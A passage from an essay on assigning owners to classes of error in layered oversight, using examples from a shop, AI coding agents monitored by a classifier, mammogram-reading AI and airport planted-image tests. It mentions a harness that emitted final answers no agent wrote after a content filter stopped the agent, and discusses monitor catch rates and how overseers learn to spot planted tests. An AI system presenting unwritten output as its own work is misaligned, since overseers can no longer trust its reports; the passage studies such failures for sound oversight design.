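Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs by one system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software then produced a final answer that no agent had written. Existing lists of agent failures had no category for this, and the people who had labelled the runs blamed a different agent in most of these cases. Wang and colleagues identified the pattern by searching the text of the logs, so this finding doesn't depend on the language model that annotated the other results.

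The default owner is there for such errors. Telling someone to catch "anything else that goes wrong" would only create another residual duty that nobody could carry out. The default owner needs a more definite job:

- receive every report of an error that fits no class
- spend a fixed amount of time looking across the whole system, with no queue to clear
- add new classes to the list and find an owner for each within a set time
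- pause the system if an error can't wait

In the shop, the default owner could be the head of customer service, provided the job comes with access to the refund log and the power to stop payments. Like the safety lead in the AI coding teams, the default owner has to know what the whole system is for and be able to change any part of it. A default owner who caught 30% of the unlisted errors would reduce the loss from 205 to 175. If the company then listed that class of error and assigned it to an owner who caught 70%, the loss would fall to 135.

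A list also improves when people try it on real cases. Wang and colleagues tested their categories on 20 runs, found 14 points where the categories didn't fit, and revised them before continuing. The shop could do the same with last year's complaints before it relies on its list.

### When a layer or a model changes

Detection rates also go out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of a commercial AI that reads mammograms. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, and the older one to 87.1%. If a clinic used the Swedish rule, this update would send more cancers to two readers even though the rule stayed the same, and a worse update could send fewer. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, so an update can change one measurement without changing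 a related one.

Every rate in the coverage table should have a date and the version of the model it applies to. Chatrath and colleagues distinguish changes that require new tests from those that require only recalculation. A company that raises its reliability target can recalculate from its existing records, but it has to run the tests again if it changes the agent, the agent's tools or the kind of cases the agent handles.

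Repeating every test after every update would be expensive, but some results matter much more than others. In the coding example, if the classifier's catch rate for data leaks fell from 95% to 85%, the loss would rise by 40. A ten-point fall in its catch rate for wrong business rules wouldn't change the loss, because the person owns that class. So the company should retest the classifier on leaks first.

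Reusing the same planted errors creates a different problem, because overseers may learn to recognise them. Officers at the airport caught more and more of the planted images over the four years. Buser and colleagues couldn't tell whether the officers had become better at the job or had come to know the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year. It is safer to keep some planted errors in reserve and use them only after a major change.

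Removing a layer of checking needs the most care. Before removing one, a manager should list the classes of error it catches and find a new owner for each. Before Uber took the second operator out of its cars, for example, it could have asked both operators to list everything the second one noticed. If no one can take on a class, the manager has to keep the layer or openly accept that no one is responsible for catching those errors.

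### What owners neglect

The hardest objection to answer is that people concentrate on whatever their manager measures. Some airports reward or penalise officers according to how many planted images they catch, which gives them a reason to learn what planted images look like. Buser and colleagues also warn that officers who encounter threats only as planted images may wrongly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that it contains no planted image. They recommend keeping covert tests for this reason and because planted images can't test hand searches.

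The shop can reduce the problem by planting errors from every class on the list, including the rare ones, and by varying the proportions so the clerk can't predict which class will come next. It could use the results to choose owners and improve training, but not to set pay. None of this gives the clerk a reason to look for errors that aren't on the list.

Ahuja's study shows why those errors still matter. One of its answer keys was wrong, so two models lost marks for correct answers while a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. Every automated check passed, and the error came to light only because an implausible result prompted an investigation. An organisation that uses a wrong answer key for its planted errors could likewise train its overseers to make mistakes.

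Planted errors can't measure that kind of alertness well, because each one is unexpected only the first time it is used. The default owner's fixed hours protect some time for it, but a manager will still want to know whether those hours are worth paying for. If the manager counted the new classes the default owner adds, the owner would probably add a lot of trivial ones. The manager would do better to read a few of the entries each quarter and ask how much harm each error would have done if nobody had noticed it.
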